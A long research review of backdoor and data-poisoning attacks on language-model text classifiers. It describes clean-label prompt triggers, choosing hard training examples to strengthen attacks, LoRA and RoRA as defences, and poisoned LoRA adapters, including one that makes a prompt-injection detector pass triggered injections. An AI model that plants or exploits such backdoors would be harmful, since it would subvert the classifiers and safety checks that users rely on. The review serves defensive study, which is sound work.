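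- The pseudocode in the appendix ranks texts in the opposite order from the description in the main text. The appendix's own example agrees with the main text.
- The preprint lists four datasets and three models among its contributions, but its results cover three datasets and two models.

### Would the trigger work on a clean model?

CSI favours trigger prompts that already tilt the model towards the target label. A strong enough prompt of this kind would mislead even a classifier that had not been poisoned. Xu and colleagues' separate phrase-based attack succeeded about half the time without any poisoning. A fair test of CSI therefore has to subtract the trigger's success rate on a clean model from its success rate on the poisoned one.

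When Shen and colleagues rewrote SST-2 texts in the style of poetry, a poisoned BERT gave the target label 93.35% of the time, but a clean BERT also did so 79.45% of the time, so only about 14 points were due to the backdoor. With a trigger based on sentence structure, the rates were 98.18% for the poisoned model and 25.46% for the clean one. With a rare word as the trigger, they were 100% and 8.92%. Shen and colleagues attributed some of the clean model's errors to rewritten texts that were unlike anything in the training data, and some to rewriting that had changed the true label.

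Adding a prompt before a review shouldn't change what the review means, so the second cause hardly applies to CSI. The first cause might apply, and so might the deliberate tilt of the trigger. But Xie and colleagues report low attack success for clean models, from 8.52% to 23.19%. If they obtained those figures with CSI's triggers, nearly all of CSI's success in the main comparison came from the poisoning.

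However, the rows for the clean models don't list the trigger used. It probably wasn't ProAttack's, at least on SST-2, because a clean BERT of the same accuracy mislabelled 11.20% of the negative reviews with that trigger in the earlier test, compared with 9.87% here. The lower figure may come from CSI's trigger, a different run, or reviews without any trigger.

The ablation has no clean model for comparison, although the ablation is where that comparison matters most. A few-shot classifier is less sure of its answers, so a slanted prompt could change more of them without a backdoor. If the chosen prompt sent 60% of other-class inputs to the target label in a clean few-shot model, the backdoor would account for only about 39 of the 99 points. If the clean rate were 10%, it would account for about 89. The few-shot results don't rule out either rate.

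The training conditions also favoured the attacker. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each dataset to maximise attack success without reducing clean accuracy by more than 2%. A data supplier doesn't set the user's learning rate, so the results show what the attack can do when the user happens to choose a suitable one. They also don't show how the attack performs on larger models, because BERT-base and DistilBERT are both small even by 2021 standards.

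Xie and colleagues tested no defences, but they measured how natural the altered texts looked. CSI's triggers raised perplexity by 12.25, slightly more than ProAttack's template and far less than the odd tokens used by BToP and Notable, so ONION would probably miss most of CSI's triggers. They concede that closer study of the model's behaviour might reveal the attack, and two of the methods from 2023 are possible ways to do this.

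### Looking for a trigger that has to be complete

Counting how often each template appears with each label still works against CSI if the training set is large enough, but near-copies make the count easier to get wrong. Suppose an SST-2 training set contains 35 positive reviews with the complete trigger, and 35 positive and 35 negative reviews with near-copies. A defender who counts each exact wording separately finds that all 35 reviews with the complete trigger are positive, which gives a *z*-score of 5.9. Grouping all the similar wordings into one template gives 70 positive reviews out of 105, which lowers the score to 3.4.

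With 32 examples, grouping similar wordings would hide the pattern. If four positive reviews carry the trigger and four reviews from each class carry near-copies, the group has eight positive reviews out of 12. About 27% of unpoisoned sets would be at least that lopsided. Counting only the trigger's exact wording gives four positive reviews out of four, which is still not rare enough to prove anything. Replacing all the templates with a single one would remove both the trigger and the near-copies.

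Requiring the exact trigger might help the defender once the model is in use. Negative augmentation teaches the model to ignore incomplete triggers, so hiding one trigger word should often restore the correct label. Yang and colleagues also designed their attack, SOS, to need all of its trigger words, and MDP missed none of the SOS inputs on SST-2. *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also aimed to counter SOS.

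The default trigger length in CSI is seven words. If a defender hides each word with a probability of one fifth, as MDP roughly does, all seven stay visible in 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the copies. Those copies should keep the target label, and most of the others should lose it. Scoring each copy 1 if the full trigger is visible and 0 otherwise gives a standard deviation of 0.41, practically the same as the 0.40 for a one-word trigger, which MDP detects well. ProAttack's trigger should be harder to find this way, because many copies with missing words would still activate the backdoor.

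STRIP would have the opposite problem. It flags texts whose label stays the same when a quarter of the words change, but all seven words of a trigger would survive that change only 13% of the time. The label of a text with CSI's trigger would therefore change as easily as an ordinary text's. A defender who knows nothing about the attack can't tell whether to look for inputs whose predictions change too little or too much, and might have to look for both.

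Another possibility is to delete one word at a time and count how many deletions change the label. Few should do so in a clear-cut review, but about seven should if the review contains a seven-word trigger that works only when complete. Reviews near the class boundary would also change label often, causing false alarms.

No one has tested these predictions on CSI. A model that has learned to ignore triggers with missing words might still respond to a trigger with a masked word. The false trigger rates come from only a few look-alike prompts, so other incomplete versions may activate the backdoor more often. MDP doesn't mask the template, so it could expose the trigger only if the trigger were part of a review.

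## To 2025: does the contrast explanation hold in other clean-label studies?

Xie and colleagues hypothesize that a model learns a trigger more readily from texts that point only weakly to the target label. If so, an attacker should need to alter fewer of these hard texts than typical ones, whether or not the classifier uses prompts. Several teams have tested this on ordinary classifiers, using rare words, inserted sentences and writing styles as triggers. The prediction mostly held for BERT and similar pretrained models, but altering hard texts helped only slightly for a network trained from scratch. All the text studies used thousands of training examples, and their results also fit explanations other than contrast.

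### Harder images

The idea comes from image classification. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, first added a trigger to correctly labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. This mostly failed, and even when they altered a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then slightly distorted the images before adding the trigger, which made them hard for a separate model to recognise but left the labels believable to a person. With 75 such images, or 1.5% of the target class, the success rate passed 50% for half of the classes. A little random noise also strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it, even though very noisy images are the hardest to recognise.

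### Rewriting texts to make them harder

*KALLIMA* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to text by replacing influential words in target-class texts with near-synonyms until several models became less sure of the label, then adding a trigger. The attack on BERT-base altered 10% of the target class in SST-2 (about 5% of the whole training set) and AG News (2.5%), and 5% of the target class in OLID. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with ordinary clean-label poisoning, with the harder texts, and with changed labels.

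| Trigger | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 54.4 / 82.6 / 87.7 | 81.8 / 90.4 / 91.3 | 40.9 / 63.3 / 69.3 |
| Rare word | 56.2 / 98.8 / 100 | 87.4 / 99.8 / 100 | 91.7 / 99.9 / 100 |
| Inserted sentence | 95.3 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 100 / 100 |
| Translation there and back | 66.7 / 80.0 / 81.0 | 88.1 / 93.2 / 92.1 | 32.8 / 71.6 / 78.6 |

The harder texts raised the success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and in the twelfth it was already 100%. The average gain was 15 points, and most attacks came close to the success rate reached with changed labels. On SST-2, Chen and colleagues also varied how much the rewriting lowered the models' confidence. Larger drops made the attack more successful, as the hypothesis predicts, but also made the texts less fluent.

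Rewriting could have changed the meaning of some texts and made their labels wrong, in which case the attack would not be fully clean-label. To check, five people labelled a sample of the SST-2 texts, and their labels matched the intended ones about as often for the harder texts as for the ordinary poisoned ones. The sample had only 20 harder texts per trigger, so the check could have missed a moderate number of doubtful labels.

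Gupta and Krishna, whose comparison of defences came up earlier, rewrote texts until RoBERTa mislabelled them, then used them to attack BERT-base with a rare word as the trigger. On a version of SST-2 with about 60,600 training texts, an attack that changed labels gained complete control with fewer than 300 altered examples, while ordinary clean-label poisoning needed almost 3,000. The rewritten texts cut the clean-label number to as little as a fifth, which on SST-2 would be about 600, or 1% of the training set. (One caption gives a tenfold saving, but the abstract and conclusion give a fifth.) On MNLI, the ordinary clean-label attack needed 1,500 examples.

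In the third dataset, Enron, the classifier sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail. The ordinary clean-label attack needed more than 10,000 altered emails, and clean accuracy fell from 99.4% to 52.5%. With the rewritten emails, clean accuracy stayed at 99.3%. Gupta and Krishna attribute the drop to an imbalance between the labels. If most legitimate emails in the training set carry the trigger, a classifier may learn to treat emails without it as spam. Turner and colleagues saw the same failure when they altered every image in the target class. Hard examples can therefore make an attack less noticeable, because the attacker can alter less of the class.

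Gupta and Krishna assume that the rewriting leaves every label correct and report no check by human readers. Their example replaces "extravagant" with "extreme" in a phrase about the confidence of exiled aristocrats. The original phrase has a positive label in the dataset, but a reader could interpret the new version as positive or negative.

### Choosing hard texts

An attacker can also choose texts that are already hard to classify, without changing their wording. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, by Kirci and Gursoy, compares three methods of selecting such texts against random selection. The attacker first trains a BERT model on the data and uses it to compute the probability of the correct label for each target-class text. The first method selects the texts with the lowest probabilities, including those the model gets most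 badly wrong. The other two select texts close to the class boundary, one just above 50% and the other just below it.

Kirci and Gursoy tested four triggers on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and an LSTM, an older kind of network that they trained from scratch. They altered 2% of each whole training set, which is 138 texts for SST-2, 154 for a hate-speech dataset and 450 for IMDB. Each dataset column in the table gives attack success rates averaged over the 16 combinations of model and trigger.

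| How the attacker chose texts | SST-2 | Hate speech | IMDB | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.6% | 40.7% | 38.2% | 42.2% |
| Lowest confidence | 65.5% | 60.1% | 77.4% | 67.7% |
| Just above 50% | 65.9% | 38.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% |
| Just below 50% | 43.2% | 42.2% | 74.0% | 53.1% |

Choosing the lowest-confidence texts beat random choice in 37 of the 48 combinations, lost in nine and tied in two. Both methods used the same trigger in each comparison, so ordinary errors on triggered texts can't easily explain the gain.

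Some of the figures are unreliable, however. Six of the random-choice runs had a success rate of zero and a clean accuracy of exactly 49.9% or 86.0%, apparently because the classifier gave every text the same label. One of the lowest-confidence runs failed in the same way. Two random-choice results for hate speech also repeat the SST-2 figures to the last digit, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out the eight affected combinations lowers the average gain from 25.5 points to 21, so the main result still holds. In the remaining combinations where the lowest-confidence texts did worse than random ones, the difference was at most seven points.

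The gain averaged 30 points for BERT and 27 for DistilBERT, but only three for the LSTM. The LSTM's small gain doesn't seem to be due to BERT choosing the texts it learned from. When another LSTM chose the texts for the inserted-sentence trigger, the attack succeeded 15.7% of the time on IMDB and 84.0% on SST-2, compared with 13.0% and 86.7% for random choice.

One possible reason is that a network without pretraining has to learn to recognize praise while it learns the trigger, so every text is hard for it at first. Randomly chosen texts did work better on the LSTM than on BERT, with an average success rate of 58.1% compared with 42.1%. For pretrained models, the success rate depended on which model was used to measure difficulty. With the same trigger on IMDB, texts that were hard for BERT gave a success rate of 90.3% against RoBERTa, while texts that were hard for the LSTM gave 5.0%, no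 better than random ones.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* reports a similar benefit from choosing low-confidence examples, which helped all five attacks tested on RoBERTa across four datasets. But the clean model in that study scored the texts after the trigger was added, so the ranking favoured examples that still looked unlike the target class with the trigger in place.

### Other explanations

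The simplest explanation is that the trigger must contribute more to the prediction when the text is hard to classify. Suppose the text and the trigger each multiply the odds of the target label, and training continues until every altered text has a 99% probability of that label, or odds of 99 to 1. A text that reaches 95% without the trigger has odds of 19 to 1, so the trigger only needs to multiply them by about 5.2. A text at 50% has even odds, so the trigger must multiply them by 99.

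If someone adds the trigger to a negative review that the model considers 5% likely to be positive, multiplying the odds by 5.2 raises that probability to 22%, so the label stays negative. Multiplying them by 99 raises it to 84%, which changes the label to positive. Chen and colleagues make essentially this argument, and add that the gap may shrink during training as the model also learns to recognise the hard texts.

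This account doesn't address the other half of the contrast hypothesis, that the trigger should already point to the target label. Rare words hardly do, yet they worked well in these studies. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which concerns images, observes that research on choosing samples has overlooked how the choice interacts with the trigger. Testing that interaction would require pairing both neutral triggers and ones that point to the target label with easy and hard texts, then subtracting each trigger's effect on a clean model.

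Weakening the honest features in a text may not be enough either. The attack by Turner and colleagues became less effective when they used heavy noise, which removes nearly everything recognisable from an image. They suggest that a model trained on such images learns to follow the trigger when there is little other evidence, which doesn't prepare it to do so when an image clearly shows something else. Their other distortions added features of a wrong class, so the model had to learn to follow the trigger despite contrary evidence. A text with few features of any class might then be less useful to an attacker than one with features that suggest the wrong class.

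Gupta and Krishna's explanation is that a rewritten positive review that falls on the negative side of the class boundary resembles a negative review mislabelled as positive, so it works like a dirty-label example. If closeness to the boundary mattered most, the two rules that pick texts near 50% should have done best. On average they did worse than the lowest-confidence rule, although texts just above 50% did equally well on SST-2.

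On SST-2, altering texts to which BERT gave just under 50% probability of the correct class worked less well than altering random ones. This seems to conflict with any theory that hard texts make the attack stronger, but there may have been too few of them. For 138 target-class texts to fall below 50%, BERT would have to misclassify about 4% of that class in its own training data. If it misclassified fewer, the attacker altered fewer texts than with random selection, and the comparison was unfair. Kirci and Gursoy don't report how many texts qualified.

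As with CSI, part of the advantage of low-confidence texts could come from wrong labels. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) searched for correctly labelled positive texts that a model rated as negative, but many of the texts they found were mislabelled, and they removed these by hand. Kirci and Gursoy describe no such step. Repeating Kirci and Gursoy's comparison with hand-checked labels would show how much of the 21-point gain remains.

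### Inspecting the hard examples first

Whichever explanation is right, a defender with limited time should start with the low-confidence examples. In the SST-2 test by Kirci and Gursoy, the attacker altered 138 of about 3,460 target-class reviews. If the defender's ranking matched the attacker's, the 300 lowest-confidence reviews would include all 138, so nearly half of them would contain the trigger. If the attacker had chosen at random, only about 12 of the 300 would contain it. The labels will mostly be correct, so the defender should look for wording or style that the low-confidence reviews share.

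The ranking should come from a model that hasn't learned the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that their altered images had training losses no higher than those of clean images, because the model was using the trigger. Without the trigger, the loss on the same images stayed high. In a separate test with wrong labels, they ranked 50,000 images using a classifier trained on 1,024 clean ones. The first 300 contained about 20 of the 100 poisoned images, while a random selection of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

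Results for text are mixed. Wan and colleagues removed half of the poisoned examples by dropping the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss, but the result depended heavily on when in training they measured the loss. Ranking by perplexity worked much worse for Gupta and Krishna, who would have had to read about 20,000 SST-2 texts to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

A user with 32 examples has no spare data to train a separate model. The user could hold out four texts, train on the other 28, score the four, and repeat until every text has a score. But if several texts carry a trigger, the 28 will usually include some of them. The model may then learn the trigger and rank the held-out poisoned texts as easy instead of hard.

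The scores are also noisy. Suppose one positive review's probability averages 65% and another's 80%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points across training sets. The difference then averages 15 points with a standard deviation of about 21, so the two reviews rank in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If this pair is typical, about 29 of the 120 pairs among sixteen positive reviews will be in the wrong order. Averaging scores over new splits helps only partly, because any two training sets of 28 share at least 24 texts. The same noise may have limited how well samples could be chosen in the few-shot tests by Xie and colleagues.

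With a prompt-based classifier, the user can score the texts without training on them. The user puts each one into a neutral template and reads the label probabilities from the pretrained model, which can't have learned a trigger from the 32 examples. In tests by Gao and colleagues, zero-shot RoBERTa-large classified 83.6% of SST-2 reviews correctly. At that rate it would misclassify about five of 32 unpoisoned texts, and often between three and seven, so four poisoned texts would not stand out among these errors. With so few examples, reading all 32 and comparing their wording is better than relying on the scores.

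## Limiting how far the weights can move: low-rank fine-tuning as a defence

A user who can't identify the poisoned examples may still be able to limit what a model learns from them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains only a small correction to them. A 2025 study from the team that developed ProAttack, which uses a prompt template as its trigger, reported that LoRA with a low rank greatly reduced the attack's success. Two 2026 studies seem to contradict this. In one, LoRA left an existing backdoor almost untouched, and in the other, a LoRA correction learned a new backdoor from 25 examples. Much of the conflict comes from differences in where the backdoor entered and whether the attacker changed the labels. Even allowing for those differences, LoRA looks less dependable than the 2025 results suggest.

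### A small correction to a fixed matrix

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry in such a matrix *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*, where *r* is the rank. The scale of the correction is set by *α*. Training changes only *A* and *B*, which together contain 2*dr* numbers, compared with *d*² in *W*. For example, a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 4, *A* and *B* have 4,096 numbers each, so training changes 8,192 numbers, or about 0.8% as many.

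The rank limits how many features of the input the correction can respond to. Each row of *A* computes one weighted sum of the 1,024 input values, and the matching column of *B* adds a fixed pattern to the output in proportion to that sum. A rank-4 correction therefore depends on four such sums. Unlike the weight penalty that Utama and colleagues used against word-overlap shortcuts, the rank doesn't limit the size of the correction. In practice, the corrections tend to be small. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) measured them in BERT and RoBERTa and found that their largest effects were far weaker than those of the pretrained weights.

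### Can a low-rank correction hold a backdoor?

According to Help Net Security, the defence relies on a low-rank correction having too little capacity to tie a trigger to a label, which supposedly requires changes to all of a model's parameters.

This can't be the whole explanation, because even a rank-1 correction can in principle hold a simple backdoor. If its one feature is high whenever the trigger template is present, and its one output pattern favours the word "great", the template will push every review towards "positive". The trainable parameters also far outnumber the examples in a few-shot training set. Adding rank-4 corrections to two matrices in each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers gives 48 × 8,192 = 393,216 trainable parameters, or over 12,000 for each of 32 training examples. Yao and colleagues also planted a working backdoor by training only a prompt, with all the model's weights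 frozen, although in their case the attacker ran the training.

A more plausible explanation is that LoRA limits how much training can correct the model, leaving little room to learn the trigger as well as the text. A prompt-based classifier can already do much of the task before any training, so a small adjustment may be enough to fit clean-label examples without relying on the trigger. This is less likely when an attacker changes the labels, because the text no longer matches them. If this untested explanation is correct, LoRA should protect better against clean-label attacks than against attacks that change labels.

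*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) starts from the related idea that models learn a planted association faster than the real task. Its method, MuScleLoRA, combines low-rank corrections with rescaling that encourages the model to learn the slower patterns. The right scaling depends on the model's structure and capacity, so the user has to find it through preliminary training.

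However, *LoRA Security*, a summary of research comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning, reports that LoRA is more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, which corrupts training data to make a model worse overall. A low-rank correction has less freedom to overwrite the effects of the bad examples.

### The 2025 tests against ProAttack

The LoRA defence appeared in the journal version of the ProAttack study, *Clean-label backdoor attack and defence*. According to Help Net Security, it lowered attack success substantially on several datasets and largely preserved clean accuracy. It also worked against clean-label versions of two older attacks, one triggered by a rare word and the other by an inserted sentence. When the researchers raised the rank, attack success rose again. Help Net Security gives no success rates for individual ranks, so it is unclear from its account whether rank 4, 8 or 16 was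 low enough.

Prompt-tuning and VeRA, which also train few parameters, gave results similar to LoRA's. Prompt-tuning trains only a continuous prompt. VeRA uses low-rank matrices as LoRA does, but fills them with fixed random numbers and trains only scaling factors. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix at rank 4, VeRA trains 1,028 numbers, compared with 8,192 for LoRA. The similar results suggest that the protection comes from restricting the trainable parameters, not from something specific to LoRA.

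The researchers compared LoRA with four other defences: ONION, SCPD, back-translation and fine-pruning. Back-translation translates a text into another language and back to try to remove the trigger. Fine-pruning removes model units that are mostly inactive on clean texts, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. None of these four defences stopped ProAttack on every dataset, and some lowered clean accuracy. An ordinary prompt template may be especially hard for fine-pruning to counter, because the units that respond to its words are probably active on clean texts too.

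NTU reports that 97% to 100% of attacks still worked against the earlier defences in one scenario, and 21% to 85% in another. The first range and the 21% match the 2023 results for ONION and SCPD, so the figures may come from the same tests on full training sets.

Zhao Shuai, the first author, told Help Net Security that the best LoRA rank depends on the task, and that the need for careful tuning limits LoRA as a general defence. Tuning the rank for security is difficult because a user who doesn't know the trigger can measure clean accuracy but not attack success. The team designed the defence for clean-label attacks and left its effect on attacks with changed labels for further study.

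### A backdoor already in the weights

Luong and Chen studied a user who downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it on clean data. They planted the backdoors by fully fine-tuning BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and LLaMA on a dataset similar to the user's, in which 1,500 correctly labelled texts contained a trigger. When the user's dataset was SST-2, the attacker's was IMDB film reviews. Every attack succeeded more than 95% of the time before the user's fine-tuning. The user then fine-tuned the model using LoRA, with rank 8 for BERT and RoBERTa and rank 16 for LLaMA. The table shows the percentage of attacks on SST-2 that still succeeded afterwards. RoRA is Luong and Chen's modified version of LoRA.

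| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare token | 77.63 | 99.70 | 7.48 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.24 | 100 | 10.45 |
| RoBERTa, rare token | 13.75 | 99.74 | 6.49 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.35 | 87.09 | 17.05 |
| LLaMA, rare token | 33.66 | 100 | 2.31 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.19 | 100 | 11.88 |

Plain LoRA did almost nothing to remove the backdoor. On average, 97.8% of attacks still worked, compared with 36.1% after full fine-tuning. This is because LoRA freezes the pretrained weights, which here contain the backdoor.

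The figures for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA come from an earlier paper by Zhao and co-authors, while the RoRA figures are the best of several runs by Luong and Chen. Using the best run favours RoRA, but would not easily explain such a large gap to plain LoRA. In the earlier paper's tests on three datasets, 14% to 41% of the rare-token attacks and 44% to 98% of the sentence attacks still worked after back-translation.

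Researchers had usually blamed LoRA's failure to remove backdoors on its low rank. Luong and Chen blame the strength and direction of the correction instead. They measure strength by a matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. For a simplified linear classifier, they calculate how much the correction must be scaled up before it outweighs the backdoor. On a triggered text, the pretrained weights favour the target label and the correction should favour the true one. The true label wins if the scale *s* exceeds

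$$s^* = \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl} - \rho_{tr}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{pre}}{\sigma_{\Delta}}$$

Here *σ_pre* and *σ_Δ* are the largest singular values of the pretrained weights and of the correction. The other three quantities lie between 0 and 1. *ρ_bd* is how strongly the pretrained weights favour the target label on triggered texts, *ρ_cl* is how strongly the correction favours the true label on clean texts, and *ρ_tr* bounds how much adding the trigger can change the correction's effect. If *ρ_bd* is 0.4, *ρ_cl* is 0.6, *ρ_tr* is 0.2, and the singular values are 20 and 0.5, the threshold is 0.4/0.4 × 40 = 40. With *α* = 16 and rank 8, as in the BERT and RoBERTa experiments, LoRA's scale is 2, so the correction would be 20 times too weak.

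The published proof needs an upper limit on how strongly the pretrained weights can favour the target label, but the assumption it cites gives only a lower limit. Setting *ρ_bd* to 1, its largest possible value, fixes this gap and raises the threshold in the example to 100. The general conclusion still holds, since a weak or badly aligned correction is not guaranteed to outweigh a strong backdoor.

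An experiment on LLaMA supports the idea that the strength of a correction matters. Luong and Chen trained an ordinary LoRA correction on SST-2 and then multiplied it by larger and larger factors. Attack success stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply. The rank stayed the same throughout, so low rank alone doesn't prevent a correction from overcoming a backdoor. But at a scale of 128, clean accuracy fell too, so multiplying the correction isn't a sufficient remedy. Luong and Chen's experiments on rank used only RoRA, so they don't show whether a higher rank would help plain LoRA.

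### Strengthening the correction

RoRA changes LoRA in three ways. During training, it randomly switches off about a tenth of the pretrained weights, so the correction has to contribute more to the task. A penalty discourages the correction from using the same directions as the pretrained weights, since the trigger may rely on some of them. After training, RoRA scales up the correction in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the pretrained weights.

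Most of the reduction in attack success came from the random switching-off. Used alone on SST-2, it reduced attack success to between 10% and 23% in three of four tests, and to 65.68% for the sentence trigger in RoBERTa. The penalty alone worked well in only one of the four, and left the sentence trigger successful at least 93% of the time. This may be because the penalty's formula covers all the directions in the pretrained weights. If a square weight matrix has full rank, those include every possible direction, so the penalty limits only the size of the correction. To influence its direction as well, the penalty would have to cover only the leading directions.

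RoRA also depends on the share of weights switched off, which a user would find hard to choose. When this share was 5% instead of 10% in LLaMA, the rare-token attack still succeeded 54.13% of the time. Luong and Chen tried several values, but a user without triggered texts couldn't see this difference in attack success.

The results on customer reviews were as good as those on SST-2, but the CoLA results are hard to interpret. After full fine-tuning, between 98% and 100% of attacks on CoLA still worked. The target label was 0, which in CoLA's usual coding means "ungrammatical". Inserting a nonsense token or an unrelated sentence can make a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, so some of the attacks counted as successful may be correct answers. RoRA reduced the rare-token rate in BERT to 4.85%, so the classifier labelled nearly all the sentences containing the nonsense token as grammatical.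 Without the rates for an untampered classifier, the CoLA figures don't show how much of the backdoor any method removed.

### A new backdoor from 25 examples

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in LoRA corrections themselves. People often share such corrections as small files called adapters, which others download and add to a public model. Lelle's main test added a rank-16 adapter to the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The adapter was meant to detect prompt injections, which are texts that try to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. Each text came with a fixed instruction, and the model answered with one of two label words, so the set-up closely resembles prompt-based fine-tuning.

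In a dirty-label poisoning attack, Lelle took injection texts from the training set, inserted a trigger phrase, relabelled them as harmless and added them to the 546 original examples. With 25 such texts, the adapter classified every triggered injection in the test set as harmless, while clean accuracy was about 95%. (The paper gives the poisoning rate as 4.2%, but 25 out of 571 is 4.4%.) An adapter trained without poisoned texts made this error on only 1.7% of triggered injections, so nearly all of the effect came from the backdoor.

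The attack became effective over a narrow range of poisoned-text counts. Ten poisoned texts had no measurable effect. Averaged over three runs, the success rate was 31.1% with 15 texts, 72.8% with 20 and 93.9% with 24. The next table shows the effect of rank with 25 poisoned texts.

| Rank | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8% |
| 16 | 100% |
| 32 | 100% |

Lowering the rank from 16 to 8 therefore roughly halved the attack's success. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6% across ranks, so a user could lower the rank here with almost no loss of accuracy. But a classifier that misses half of the triggered attacks is not safe, and an attacker could easily add more than 25 poisoned texts.

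Model size also mattered. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, five poisoned texts gave a success rate of 58%, and 15 were enough for complete control. A rank that partly protects a small model may therefore not protect a larger one at all.

The backdoors also responded to wording that only resembled the trigger. The trigger cited a technical standard, and other citations from the same series activated the Qwen backdoor 96% of the time on average, compared with 17% for similar citations from other standards bodies. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters instead learned to react to the trigger's first word, whatever followed it. Because that word is an ordinary one, users of that adapter could set off the backdoor by accident.

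This offers a way to test a downloaded adapter. Lelle tried many phrases in front of injection texts and looked for unusual jumps in the share classified as harmless. When the phrases included some close to the trigger, the test separated the poisoned adapters from the clean ones perfectly. Without such phrases, it still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters, with no false alarms. Inspecting the adapter's weights worked perfectly on the small Qwen model but did little better than guessing on the larger one.

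*LoRAScan* (2026) instead checks individual prompts for sudden spikes in the values that an adapter's *A* matrices produce. It covered 75 adapters on five models. On one model, it reduced the success rate of a backdoor that produces negative replies from 100% to 4.8%, and that of a backdoor that bypasses safety training from 85.86% to zero.

### How much of the conflict remains

The studies tested LoRA in different situations:

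| | 2025 journal study | Luong and Chen | Lelle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the backdoor | user's training data | pretrained weights | adapter's training data |
| Labels of the poisoned texts | correct | correct | changed |
| LoRA rank | low, then higher | 8 or 16 | 8, 16 or 32 |
| Attack success with LoRA | much lower at low rank | 84% to 100% | 53% at rank 8, 100% at 16 and 32 |

The 2025 results are compatible with those of Luong and Chen. LoRA changes the model less than full fine-tuning does, so the training data has less influence. This helps if the model is clean and the data is poisoned, but hurts if the model is poisoned and the data is clean. The weight penalty from 2021 should have the same drawback, since it would preserve a backdoor in the pretrained weights along with the useful abilities.

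The two problems therefore call for opposite remedies. RoRA strengthens whatever the correction has learned, so if the training data contained a trigger, RoRA could strengthen the trigger's effect too. A user who trusts neither the model nor the data gets contradictory advice, and these studies don't test that case. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* lists a poisoned model trained on poisoned data among the situations that need further work.

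Lelle's result is harder to reconcile with the 2025 study, because in both the backdoor came from the data used to train the correction. The results probably differ partly because only Lelle changed the labels. In both studies, a higher rank made the attack stronger. Repeating Lelle's experiment with correct labels at ranks 4, 8 and 16 would show how much of the protection depends on the labels.

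LoRA multiplies its correction by *α*/*r*, so an experiment that changes the rank may also change the strength of the correction. For example, if *α* stays at 16, going from rank 8 to rank 32 reduces that factor from 2 to 0.5. Luong and Chen's work suggests that strength can matter a lot, so a fair test of rank should control for it.

Low rank is a possible defence only for users who do their own training, because the publisher of a downloaded adapter has already chosen its rank. With a clean base model and correctly labelled data from an uncertain source, the lowest rank that keeps clean accuracy is a sensible choice. That rank is hard to find in the 16-shot setting, because a few held-out reviews can't reveal a small loss of accuracy.

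### Attacks and defences on larger language models

*ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 attacks on 12 language models in more than 1,300 experiments. Seven of the attacks train a small set of parameters, as LoRA does, and the other five only change what the model reads. The models include Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The table shows the success rates of some of these attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The first row gives each class's share of the texts if all classes are equally common.

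| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class's share of the texts | 50.0% | 25.0% | 7.1% |
| Rare word, few parameters trained (BadNets) | 51.5% | 27.4% | 7.9% |
| Virtual prompt injection, few parameters trained | 81.5% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Optimised trigger, few parameters trained (GBTL) | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Poisoned examples in the prompt (ICLAttack) | 43.5% | 22.5% | 10.6% |
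| Malicious instruction in the prompt (IBA) | 100% | 97.6% | 50.4% |

The BadNets figures are very close to those in the first row, probably because the success rate includes texts that already belonged to the target class. A model with no backdoor would then score about the same. If so, the reported success rate of 51.5% on SST-2 means that the attack had practically no effect, and neither did the examples in the prompt.

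These failures don't show that training few parameters protects a model. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, BadNets succeeded 100% of the time on AG News. Other attacks that trained few parameters controlled the smaller model almost completely. On a dataset of tweets, one of these other attacks succeeded 100% of the time with the smaller model, but its false trigger rate was 99%, so it would be easy to notice.

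The benchmark's 12 attacks do not include ProAttack. The benchmark groups attacks by whether they involve fine-tuning, not by whether the labels stay correct, so it doesn't show how clean-label attacks compare with others. ICLAttack is the closest to a clean-label prompt attack because it relies on the examples in a prompt, and it did poorly on the three datasets in the table.

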